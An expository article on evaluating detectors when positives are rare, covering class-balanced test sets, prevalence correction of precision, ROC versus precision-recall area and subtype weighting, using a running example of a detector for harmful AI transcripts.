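# Reliability of class-balanced tests when positive cases are rare

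## Rare positives and balanced test sets

Many tests sort cases into positives and negatives. Positives are the cases somebody is looking for, such as a fraudulent payment, a patient with a particular disease, or a conversation in which an AI model helps a user do harm. All other cases are negatives. Prevalence is the share of positives in a stated population of cases, and it is very low for some of the things people most want to catch. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of the messages users send to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking.

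A detector is hard to evaluate when positives are rare. The obvious method is to draw cases at random, label them by hand and compare the labels with the detector's output. At prevalence p, the chance that n random cases contain no positive is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the prevalence is 0.1%, 1,000 random cases contain no positive 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and exactly one positive another 37% of the time. A tester who finds no positives learns nothing about whether the detector catches them, and one who finds a single positive can only estimate the detection rate as 0% or 100%.

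When positives are rare, testers often collect them wherever they can find them and add an equal number of negatives, whatever the prevalence of each. This is called class-balanced sampling. A balanced set lets testers measure some things that a random sample of the same size can barely measure. But it also changes what other scores mean, sometimes by a lot, and it doesn't help when no positives are available.

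### The confusion table

Suppose a company holds 100,000 transcripts of conversations with an AI model, and 100 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.1%. A detector reads every transcript and either flags it or lets it pass. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful transcripts, and by mistake it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Counting each combination of truth and output gives the confusion table:

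| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (positive) | 90 true positives | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless (negative) | 999 false alarms | 98,901 true negatives | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Many textbooks write "false negative" for a miss and "false positive" for a false alarm. The usual scores all come from these four cells:

| Score | How to compute it | Value here |
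|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (also recall, sensitivity) | true positives ÷ all positives | 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | false alarms ÷ all negatives | 999 ÷ 99,900 = 0.01 |
| Precision | true positives ÷ all flagged cases | 90 ÷ 1,089 ≈ 0.083 |
| Accuracy | correct outputs ÷ all cases | 98,991 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the true-positive rate and one minus the false-positive rate | (0.90 + 0.99) ÷ 2 = 0.945 |

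(One minus the false-positive rate has a name of its own, specificity.)

The true-positive rate uses only the top row of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the row below it. Doubling the number of harmless transcripts therefore leaves both rates unchanged, apart from chance variation. Precision and accuracy combine the two rows, so they change with prevalence even when the detector stays the same. The two rates are stable only if the cases within each class come from a fixed distribution, a condition that *ImDrug* (2022), a benchmark for machine learning in drug discovery, attaches to its own proof about balanced scores. If a tester replaces ordinary harmless transcripts with unusually tricky ones, the false-positive rate changes even if prevalence stays the same.

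It helps to keep the counts as well as the rates. *The accuracy of yes/no classification*, a University of Pennsylvania course page, warns that a table filled in with percentages alone lacks a crucial piece of information, the prevalence. The counts show that 90 of the detector's 1,089 flags are right, even though "catches 90%, with 1% false alarms" makes it sound as if a reader can mostly trust them.

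Accuracy misleads in a different way. A detector that never flags anything misses all 100 harmful transcripts but gets all 99,900 harmless ones right, so its accuracy is 99.9%. The working detector's accuracy is 99.0%, so choosing on accuracy would mean choosing the detector that never flags anything. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general rule that always answering "negative" has an accuracy of 1 − p, where p is the proportion of positives. This approaches 100% as positives get rarer. Balanced accuracy gives the detector that never flags anything (0 + 1) ÷ 2, or 50%. A detector that flags everything also gets 50%, and one that flips a coin gets 50% on average.

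In 1884 John Finley published forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in various districts of the United States, and reported that they were overwhelmingly correct. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 tornadoes forecast correctly, 23 missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado. His accuracy was 96.6%, but a critic pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Balanced accuracy reverses the order, with about 76% for Finley's forecasts and 50% for the constant forecast. Finley's forecasts did have some skill, even though a forecast with no skill would have scored higher on the measure he reported.

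### Bias and variance

A score computed from a sample is an estimate of the score in some population, and it can be wrong because of bias or variance. An estimator is the rule that turns a sample into a number, such as dividing the number of correct outputs by the number of cases. Its bias is the difference between the true value and the average of its estimates over many repeated samples. Its variance is the average squared distance of those estimates from their own average. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a single estimate tends to be from that average by chance.

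*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) derives how the rarity of positives affects the variance of performance estimates. For a random sample of N cases, the variance of estimated accuracy is A(1 − A)/N, where A is the true accuracy. The variance of the estimated true-positive rate is R(1 − R)/(Np), where R is the true rate and p is the prevalence. The denominator includes p because only positives provide information about R, and a random sample contains about Np of them.

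For 1,000 random transcripts, the two formulas give a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points for estimated accuracy and 30 points for the estimated true-positive rate. Random sampling therefore estimates accuracy well, but the idle detector scores best on accuracy. The 30-point figure is only rough, because the formulas are large-sample approximations and the sample has only one expected positive. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 100 positives, which means labelling about 100,000 random cases. At a prevalence of one in a million, Marchant and Rubinstein note, a tester can expect to label a million cases before finding the first positive.

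A balanced set of 100 positives and 100 negatives reaches the same 3 points with 200 labels, provided somebody has already found the positives. However, its accuracy is a biased estimate of accuracy over the whole population. The detector gets on average 90 positives and 99 negatives right on such a set, for an accuracy of 94.5%, which is about 4.5 points below its population accuracy of 99.0%. A balanced set ten or a hundred times larger would have the same bias, because adding cases reduces variance but doesn't make the mix of positives and negatives match the population's.

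Yet the same 94.5% is an unbiased estimate of balanced accuracy, which is 0.945. Whether a balanced set gives a biased estimate depends on which quantity is being estimated, and readers can't tell what "accuracy" refers to in a report unless it states the mixture of cases.

(There is also a milder kind of bias. Marchant and Rubinstein point out that scores which are non-linear functions of averages, as many ratios are, can be somewhat off in small random samples even when the sampling is sound. That error fades as the sample grows. Statisticians call such an estimator consistent.)

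### Three ways to balance

Most of the literature on class imbalance is about training classifiers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats resampling as a way to keep the rarer class from having too little influence on training. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) is a recent example from AI safety. Only 3.6% of its training pairs of prompt and response were harmful, so the researchers raised the share to 20% by oversampling or undersampling, and chose between strategies by how each resulting classifier performed on validation data. Researchers can judge a rebalanced training set by the classifier it produces, whereas a rebalanced test set is itself used to measure performance. The same three techniques are used to rebalance both.

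Undersampling keeps only some of the negatives. From the 100,000 transcripts, a tester would keep all 100 harmful ones and draw 100 of the 99,900 harmless ones at random, leaving graders with 200 cases. But the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, so those 100 negatives contain one false alarm on average, and 37% of the time they contain none, which makes the detector look as if it never raises a false alarm. Rare events are still the difficulty, but now they are the false alarms among the harmless transcripts. *ImDrug* makes the related objection that balancing a highly imbalanced dataset severely limits the size of the test set, because each class can have only as many cases as the rare class contains. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) adds that discarding negatives that are already labelled wastes expensive work.

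Oversampling instead adds positives until they match the negatives in number. The simplest version repeats each harmful transcript 999 times, so that 99,900 copies face 99,900 harmless transcripts. The detector now gets 89,910 positives and 98,901 negatives right out of 199,800, again 94.5%. The file is nearly twice as long but still holds only 100 distinct harmful transcripts. More elaborate methods create new positives. SMOTE, the best known, interpolates between neighbouring positives, and Gao and colleagues also describe generative models that create new cases. These cases at least differ from one another, but the tester would have to establish separately whether they resemble the harmful transcripts that real users produce.

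Reweighting keeps the same cases but changes how much each one counts. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) gives each positive a weight of 1/(2P) and each negative 1/(2N), where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives in the set. For the transcripts, these weights are 1/200 and 1/199,800. The 90 true positives contribute 90/200 = 0.45 and the 98,901 true negatives contribute 98,901/199,800 = 0.495, for a total of 0.945.

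That all three routes arrive at 94.5% (for undersampling, on average) is no coincidence, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. The appendix to *Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a medical study, sets it out. Splitting the correct outputs by class gives

accuracy = (true-positive rate) × (share of positives) + (1 − false-positive rate) × (share of negatives).

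In the full population, the shares of harmful and harmless transcripts are 0.001 and 0.999, so accuracy is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98991, and harmful transcripts contribute only 0.0009 of that total. If both shares are one half, the sum becomes the mean of the two rates, which is the definition of balanced accuracy. The documentation page for *sklearn.metrics.balanced_accuracy_score*, in the Python library scikit-learn, likewise describes the score as accuracy with class-balanced weights.

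A tester who wants balanced accuracy therefore doesn't need a balanced set. Any mixture works if it has enough cases of each class to estimate the true positive and true negative rates, since balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy partly for this reason, because their labelled sets are usually imbalanced. The number of cases collected from each class affects the variance of the estimates, but it is a mistake to let it determine which score to report, which depends on what the tester wants to know.

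Weighting the classes equally also implies a judgement about harm, even if unintended. In the reweighted score, one miss counts as much as 999 false alarms because there are 999 negatives for every positive. Lombardo and colleagues show that choosing the detector with the best accuracy on a rebalanced set also minimises the total harm from errors only when the ratio of a miss's harm to a false alarm's is about the ratio of negatives to positives. If the company thinks a missed harmful transcript is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, equal class weights can lead it to choose the wrong detector.

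### Cases the tester supplies and events the model produces

In all the tests above, the harmful transcripts existed before the test began, and the tester decided how many to show the detector. Many of the most pressing questions about AI models are instead about what a model can or will do, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish or will ever sabotage the work it is given. A positive is then a success or lapse that the tested model itself has to produce, so the tester can't simply add one to the test set.

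Collot and colleagues distinguish a golden set from a benchmark. A golden set is a collection of prompts, responses and trusted labels used to evaluate a judge, their word for the grader, the person or program that decides whether a response is positive. A benchmark is a collection of prompts that researchers give a model to measure how often it does the thing in question. Researchers can, at least in principle, balance the positive and negative responses in a golden set, but in a benchmark that balance is the result they are measuring.

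OpenAI's mental-health work involves both kinds of positive. For a detector that scans traffic, a positive is a message with signs of psychosis, and a tester can gather as many of these as the traffic holds. An undesired reply from ChatGPT is an event, so testers can choose the conversations but not how many replies will be bad. OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations and scored the replies with automated graders. An updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's standards in 92% of replies, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. Choosing hard conversations increased the number of bad replies, as intended, but it also changed the population, and OpenAI cautions that these error rates do not represent average production traffic.

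If a model fails all 1,000 independent trials of a dangerous task, none of the three methods can balance this zero-success record. Undersampling the failures to match the number of successes leaves an empty set, oversampling has no successes to repeat, and the weight 1/(2P) is undefined when P is zero. Successful runs by a more capable model are useful for checking that the grader recognises success, but they can't replace successes by the model under test, because the test is meant to establish whether that model can succeed.

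The arithmetic is the same as for the random sample of transcripts. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success on each trial will fail 1,000 trials in a row 37% of the time. But a tester who draws no harmful transcripts can look for some elsewhere, in user reports or in the output of a cruder filter. When a model has never succeeded, the tester can run more trials or work harder at elicitation (the prompts, tools, training and effort that bring out what a model can do). Until the model succeeds, the results support at most an upper bound on its success rate under the test conditions.

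## Choosing a score and correcting it for prevalence

Some of the usual scores have the same expected value on a balanced test set as in the full population, while others can be far off. *Mind your prevalence!* (2024), a paper on software that predicts the activity of chemical compounds, gives a simple way to tell which is which. The total number of cases, the prevalence, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate determine every cell of the confusion table, so a tester can rewrite any score from the table in terms of these four numbers. The total cancels out. If the prevalence cancels out too, balancing the test set doesn't bias the score.

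Write t for the true-positive rate, f for the false-positive rate and p for the prevalence. The running detector has t = 0.90 and f = 0.01, which gives these values:

| Score | In terms of t, f and p | Balanced set | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | t | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | f | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Balanced accuracy | (t + 1 − f) ÷ 2 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Accuracy | tp + (1 − f)(1 − p) | 0.945 | 0.990 |
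| Precision | tp ÷ [tp + f(1 − p)] | 0.989 | 0.083 |
| F1 | 2tp ÷ [(1 + t)p + f(1 − p)] | 0.942 | 0.151 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate, 2 × precision × rate ÷ (precision + rate). Researchers like it because it combines the two in one number, but it changes with prevalence because precision does.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the true labels and the detector's flags. For the running detector, it falls from 0.89 on a balanced set to 0.27 at a prevalence of 0.1%. Still, *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that people generally regard it as more robust to imbalance than many standard scores.

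Comparing such scores across test sets can hide a decline in performance. In a synthetic example from *Mind your prevalence!*, a model does worse on both classes in one test set than in another, with a lower true-positive rate and a higher false-positive rate. Yet its accuracy, precision and Matthews coefficient are all higher on that set, because its prevalence is 90% rather than 60%. The paper proposes recomputing every score as if the prevalence were 50%. This makes the comparison fair, but the results still don't describe a population in which positives are rare.

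### Precision at any prevalence

Bayes' theorem gives precision for any prevalence. Among all cases, a share tp are positive and flagged, and a share f(1 − p) are negative and flagged. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives

precision = tp ÷ [tp + f(1 − p)].

On a balanced set, the example detector's precision is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.005), or 98.9%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8.3%, which matches the 90 correct flags out of 1,089 in the full table. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) uses this formula to correct precision without changing the test set. The tester estimates t and f on any available mix of positives and negatives, then enters the prevalence of the population of interest.

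The correction also works directly on counts. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, multiply the true positives by the real share of positives divided by their share in the test, and do the same for the false alarms with the shares of negatives. Suppose a balanced set of 200 transcripts yields 90 true positives and one false alarm. The multipliers are 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 and 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998, so the corrected precision is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 1.998), again 8.3%. (A second false alarm would have cut it to 4.3%, so a corrected precision can be very noisy when the test has few negatives.)

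Odds are often easier to work with. The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a random case is positive, multiplied by t/f. For the running detector, t/f is 90 and the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the odds for a flagged transcript are 90 to 999. A good rule of thumb, from an example in Brabec and Machlica, is that if a detector catches every positive and its false-positive rate equals the prevalence, about half of its flags are right. The running detector's false-positive rate is ten times the prevalence of harmful transcripts.

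### Rankings that reverse

Prevalence affects some detectors' scores more than others, so the detector that scores best on a balanced set may not be the best when harmful transcripts are rare. Suppose the company has a second detector that flags 60% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of harmless ones, the rates of a hypothetical classifier in Brabec and colleagues.

| Prevalence | Precision, first detector | Precision, second detector | F1, first detector | F1, second detector |
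|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.476 | 0.858 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.057 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The first detector has the higher F1 at a prevalence of 50% (0.94 against 0.75), but the second has the higher F1 at 0.1% (0.46 against 0.15). Their F1 scores are equal at a prevalence of about 1.7%. Accuracy also reverses the ranking, with the first detector ahead by 94.5% to 80.0% on a balanced set and the second ahead by 99.9% to 99.0% at 0.1%. Balanced accuracy is always higher for the first detector, at 0.945 against 0.80, because it does not change with prevalence.

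On a balanced set, nearly all the cases that either detector flags are true positives, so F1 depends mainly on how many positives each one catches. At 0.1% prevalence, false alarms outnumber true positives for both, and the first detector raises ten times as many false alarms as the second. The detectors' ranking by precision can't reverse, because precision depends on the detector only through the ratio f/t, and the detector with the lower ratio has the higher precision at every prevalence. Their ranking by F1 can reverse because F1 combines precision with recall, which doesn't change with prevalence. Brabec and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by reporting results at whichever class ratio favours their own method.

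The company's choice of detector should depend on how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, so neither F1 nor balanced accuracy can settle it. Over 100,000 transcripts, the first detector catches 30 more harmful ones than the second and raises about 900 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra catch. The first detector is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy effectively weights a miss 999 times as heavily as a false alarm. A company that considers a miss only 10 times as bad would do better with the second detector, even though the first has a much higher balanced accuracy.

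Lombardo and colleagues use a weighted accuracy in which each case counts in proportion to the cost of getting it wrong. A further weight corrects the test set's class shares to match those of the population where the detector will run. If all misses cost the same and all false alarms cost the same, the detector with the highest weighted accuracy also has the lowest total cost. Users who are unsure of the cost ratio can average the score over a range of plausible ratios.

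The method works less well when a few cases account for most of the loss. In simulations of customers leaving a company, Lombardo and colleagues found that weighted accuracy differed noticeably from the true total cost when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in at least 60% of the revenue. Harmful transcripts may well be similarly uneven, since a single conversation that helps with a serious attack could matter more than all the others combined.

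### ROC area and precision-recall area

Each detector so far has had one fixed pair of rates. In practice, most detectors give every case a numerical score, and the user picks a threshold and flags the cases that score above it. A lower threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision against the true-positive rate.

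Researchers often summarize each curve by the area under it. The ROC area is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. It doesn't depend on prevalence, and it is 0.5 for a detector that scores cases at random. The precision-recall area changes with prevalence. For the same random detector, it equals the prevalence, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 on the company's transcripts.

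Researchers have long disagreed about whether to use the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on the ROC curve, a classifier caught 500 positives with 160 false alarms in the balanced case and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but the ROC curve was identical. They also compared two classifiers that both had an ROC area of 0.8, although one was much better among the highest-scoring cases, which a user would look at first. The precision-recall curves separated the two clearly.

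McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that imbalance is the wrong reason for choosing between the ROC area and the precision-recall area. They show that the two weight a detector's mistakes differently. The ROC area is one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. The precision-recall area uses a similar average, but first divides each false-positive rate by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so false positives there count much more than those lower down.

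For example, a test might rank ten cases from highest score to lowest, with the only two positives in second and tenth place. The ROC area is 7/16, because the positive ranks above the negative in 7 of the 16 positive-negative pairs. Swapping either the top two cases or the bottom two raises it to 8/16. The precision-recall area, computed as usual by averaging the precision at each positive, starts at 0.35. Swapping the top two raises it to 0.60, while swapping the bottom two raises it only to 0.36.

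McDermott and colleagues conclude that the precision-recall area suits tasks where only the highest-scoring cases matter and false alarms are expensive, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for screening where misses are very harmful. They searched the literature and found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better when classes are imbalanced. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it.

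They also found that choosing by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with fewer positives. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positives and one with 1%, they repeatedly made whichever change to the rankings most improved the overall score. When that score was precision-recall area, the group with more positives gained most, and in the more realistic version of the simulation the other group's ROC area fell. Choosing by ROC area improved both groups. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the tilt towards the higher-prevalence group grew as the gap widened. A company whose harmful transcripts are more common in one language than another could have the same problem.

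Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, offer a different defence of the ROC area, which is that it doesn't vary with prevalence. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases at positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, repeating each simulation 1,000 times. The ROC area stayed constant, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the random detector's area from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, didn't remove this change, because its size depends on the classifier. They respond to the complaint that the ROC area can miss differences among the top-scoring cases by suggesting that testers compute it over low false-positive rates only. With a cut-off of 0.1, this partial area separated two classifiers of the kind that Saito and Rehmsmeier had used and still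 didn't vary with prevalence.

The two sides agree on the mathematics, and much of their dispute comes from asking different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier want a plot that shows readers how reliable a detector's flags will be, while the later papers address how to compare detectors fairly across datasets with a single number. But the advice to use the ROC area when misses are serious assumes that the user can review everything flagged at a low threshold, which is often impractical when positives are rare. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the company would have to review about 10,000 harmless transcripts to find at most 100 harmful ones, so it can use only the top of the ranking even though it cares a great deal about misses.

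The same objection applies to a partial area that covers false-positive rates up to 0.1. Brabec and Machlica put the useful range for detecting network intrusions below 0.0001, which makes 99.99% of the ordinary ROC area irrelevant to that task. It is better to base the upper limit on how many flags reviewers can handle. If the company can review about 1,100 flags per 100,000 transcripts, it should compare detectors at false-positive rates up to about 0.01.

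Like F1, the precision-recall area can rank classifiers differently as prevalence changes, even though it covers every threshold. Brabec and colleagues show two classifiers whose order on this score differs between prevalences of 10% and 0.1%. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, compared rankings on balanced test sets and on sets with ten negatives per positive. It warns that conclusions from balanced sets may be wrong for the imbalanced problem, and recommends the precision-recall area as the first choice. However, this score only helps if the test set matches the prevalence in use or the score is corrected for it.

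Papers from 2026 still differ on which score to use. *VAE-Inf* (2026) repeats the claim, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier, that the precision-recall area is more informative under severe imbalance. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, selects models by average precision and also reports the ROC area. It cautions that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different prevalence. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both areas because its users need to keep the share of false alarms among detections below a fixed limit. It instead looks for the highest true-positive rate within that limit.

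For a detector with a specific use, it seems best for the company to set the threshold by how many cases its reviewers can handle, then report the true-positive rate and precision at that threshold, with precision calculated for the expected prevalence. The ROC area is still useful for comparing detectors before anyone knows how they will be used.

### When the classes themselves change

The correction for prevalence requires that the positives and negatives in the test each resemble those in use, although their proportions may differ. If they don't, t and f are wrong for the population in use, and even the correct value of p won't fix the result.

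Testers can easily break this condition by choosing negatives that are too simple to classify. Suppose the company builds its balanced set from harmful transcripts and harmless conversations about cooking, and the detector flags only 0.1% of the cooking conversations. The formula then predicts a precision of 47% at a prevalence of 0.1%. But real traffic also includes harmless conversations about medication, security research and crime novels. If the detector flags 1% of all harmless traffic, the actual precision is 8.3%. Unusually hard negatives make the predicted precision too low. If the detector flagged 10% of the negatives in the test, the formula would predict a precision below 1%.

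Saito and Rehmsmeier give a real example from programs that search genomes for the genes of microRNAs, which are small regulatory molecules. One test set used real microRNAs as positives and shuffled versions of their sequences as negatives. The other used candidates from a worm genome, with those that matched known microRNAs as positives and the rest as negatives. The ROC area of one program, MiRFinder, fell from 0.992 on the first set to 0.772 on the second, and its precision-recall area fell from 0.945 to 0.106.

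Prevalence accounts for part of the second drop, since positives made up about 7% of the first set and under 1% of the second. It can't account for the drop in ROC area, which must come from a change in the cases themselves. The shuffled negatives were probably much easier to reject, although the positives also differed between the sets. The order of the programs changed too. MiRFinder had the highest ROC area on the first set, while on the second the best was RNAmicro, which had been last of the five. (The second set did follow a method from RNAmicro's own study, which may have helped it.)

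Positives can mislead in a similar way when most of them are of one kind, because balancing positives against negatives doesn't correct the mix within each class. Suppose 90 of the company's 100 test positives are requests for help with fraud, of which the detector catches 95%, and the other 10 are attempts to plan violence, of which it catches 45%. Its overall true-positive rate is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, the figure used so far. If the two kinds are equally common in real traffic, its true-positive rate there is 0.70, and its balanced accuracy is 0.845 rather than 0.945.

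Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts*, studied how strongly the largest subtype of positives determines the overall score. They merged the categories of existing datasets into a common class and a rare one, so they knew the subtype of every positive. They then computed balanced accuracy three times on each dataset, using all the positives, only the largest subtype, and only the smallest. Across dozens of datasets from the public PMLB collection, the score for all positives correlated at 0.985 with the score for the largest subtype and at 0.789 with the score for the smallest.

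Giving cases from smaller subtypes more weight reduced this gap to 0.047 when the weights were based on the true subtype labels. Testers rarely have such labels for a test set, so a second version used weights from a classifier trained to estimate the probability that each case belonged to each subtype. This version reduced the gap to 0.129, but it still needs subtype labels in the training data.

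Some of the original gap is arithmetic, since the largest subtype contributes the most cases to the score. Maxson and colleagues give an example in which one subtype has 90% of the positives and a true-positive rate of 0.95, while the remaining subtype has a rate of 0.10. The overall rate is 0.865, which almost completely hides the failure on the smaller subtype. Weighting the two subtypes equally lowers the overall rate to 0.525.

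Smaller subtypes are sometimes easier, though. Maxson and colleagues found this on one set of chest X-rays and in one experiment on hate speech, and the weighted score went up as a result. Equal weighting also isn't right for every purpose. If the smaller subtype makes up 10% of positives in use, the correct true-positive rate for that population is 0.865. The equal-weight figure is the average of the subtype rates, which matters if the rarer kind of harm is also the worse kind. Testers should report the rate for each subtype where they can, so that readers can apply their own mixture.

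### Plotting the score when prevalence is uncertain

Even with stable classes, the correction needs a value for prevalence, which is often uncertain and may vary. Brabec and colleagues point out that a disease's prevalence can differ between the places where a test is used, and Brabec and Machlica note that the volume of traffic from a piece of malware can change sharply over time. When positives are rare and most flags are false alarms, precision is nearly proportional to prevalence. If harmful transcripts make up 0.05% of traffic instead of 0.1%, the first detector's precision is 4.3% instead of 8.3%, and at 0.2% it is 15.3%.

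Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting precision, or F1, against prevalence instead of reporting a single value. The prevalence axis should be logarithmic, so that 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are evenly spaced, and the plot can mark the test set's prevalence. Each line shows one detector at one threshold. To compare detectors over all thresholds, a tester can plot the area under the precision-recall curve against prevalence, or draw a separate precision-recall curve for each prevalence of interest.

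Such a plot also shows which conclusions hold despite uncertainty about prevalence. The second detector has the higher F1 at every prevalence between 0.05% and 0.2%, so the company doesn't need a better estimate to choose by F1. It might need one to choose by total harm. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the first detector does less total harm at a prevalence of 0.1%, but the second does less at 0.05%.

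## Dividing the test set between positives and negatives

Correcting for prevalence removes a bias but leaves the variance, which depends on how many positives and negatives the test set contains. The number of each that a tester needs depends on which score they want to estimate. For the detector in the running example, 100 harmless transcripts are nearly enough to estimate balanced accuracy but far too few to estimate precision.

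The company wants to know how the detector will perform on future traffic, so even its 100,000 transcripts are only a sample, and the rates measured on them have some chance error. The formulas below assume that the cases are independent. (Many transcripts from one user would carry less information than the formulas suggest.)

### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is half the sum of t and 1 − f. The estimate of t comes only from positives and the estimate of f only from negatives, so their chance errors are independent and their variances add. Halving the sum divides its variance by four. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, this gives

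variance of balanced accuracy = ¼ × [t(1 − t)/n₊ + f(1 − f)/n₋].

With 100 transcripts of each class, the positives contribute 0.09/100 = 0.0009 to the bracket and the negatives 0.0099/100 = 0.000099. A quarter of the total is about 0.00025, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0158. With all 99,900 negatives, their contribution shrinks to 0.0000001 and the standard error is 0.0150. Labelling another 99,800 negatives therefore reduces the standard error by only about 5%, because nearly all of it comes from the 100 positives.

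The scarcer class usually contributes most of the variance, but not always. If a detector catches 99.9% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives, then in a test set of 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, the negatives contribute nine times as much variance as the positives.

The variance formula for plain accuracy, A(1 − A)/N, can be badly wrong for balanced accuracy. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020), a tutorial on scoring classifiers of brain signals, warns that intervals for balanced accuracy are less straightforward than for accuracy because each class has its own distribution. With A = 0.945 and N = 100,000, the plain formula gives a standard error of 0.0007, about a twentieth of the correct one. On the balanced set of 200, it gives 0.0161 instead of 0.0158, so the mistake hardly matters.

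### Corrected precision

Precision is much more sensitive to the number of negatives. Taking logarithms turns the odds formula for precision into a sum, log(odds that a random case is positive) + log t − log f. The variance of the logarithm of an estimated rate is roughly the square of its relative error, meaning its standard error divided by the rate itself. If the prevalence is known exactly, then

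variance of the log odds of precision ≈ (1 − t)/(t n₊) + (1 − f)/(f n₋).

*Confidence Intervals for Predictive Values Using Data from a Case Control Study* (Mercaldo, Zhou and Lau, 2005) derives this formula for medical tests. To get a 95% interval for precision, a tester adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimated log odds, then converts the two results back to probabilities.

In the second term, f n₋ is the expected number of false alarms. When f is small, the relative error of its estimate is therefore about one divided by the square root of that number. A hundred harmless transcripts produce one false alarm on average, so the relative error is close to 100%. All 99,900 produce an average of 999, which reduces the relative error to about 3%. The table keeps the 100 positives and varies the number of negatives, assuming sample rates of exactly 0.90 and 0.01.

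| Negatives | Expected false alarms | Relative error of f | Standard error of balanced accuracy | Approximate 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 0.0158 | 1.3% to 39% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 31% | 0.0151 | 4.6% to 14% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.0150 | 6.8% to 10% |
| 99,900 | 999 | 3% | 0.0150 | 7.6% to 9.0% |

Even the wide interval in the first row is too narrow, because the formula is a large-sample approximation and the sample has only one false alarm. With t held at 0.90, an exact interval for f would put precision between about 2% and 78%.

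Most balanced sets don't reproduce the true rates, either. In 37% of sets, the detector raises no false alarms, and the corrected precision is 100%. Another 37% have exactly one false alarm, which gives the correct precision of 8.3% if the detector also catches 90 of the 100 positives. Two false alarms, which occur in 18% of sets, give 4.3%, and three or more give less than 3%. The average over all these sets is about 41%, nearly five times the true precision. The correction for prevalence is consistent, so this bias would shrink as the sample grew, but 100 negatives are far too few to make it small.

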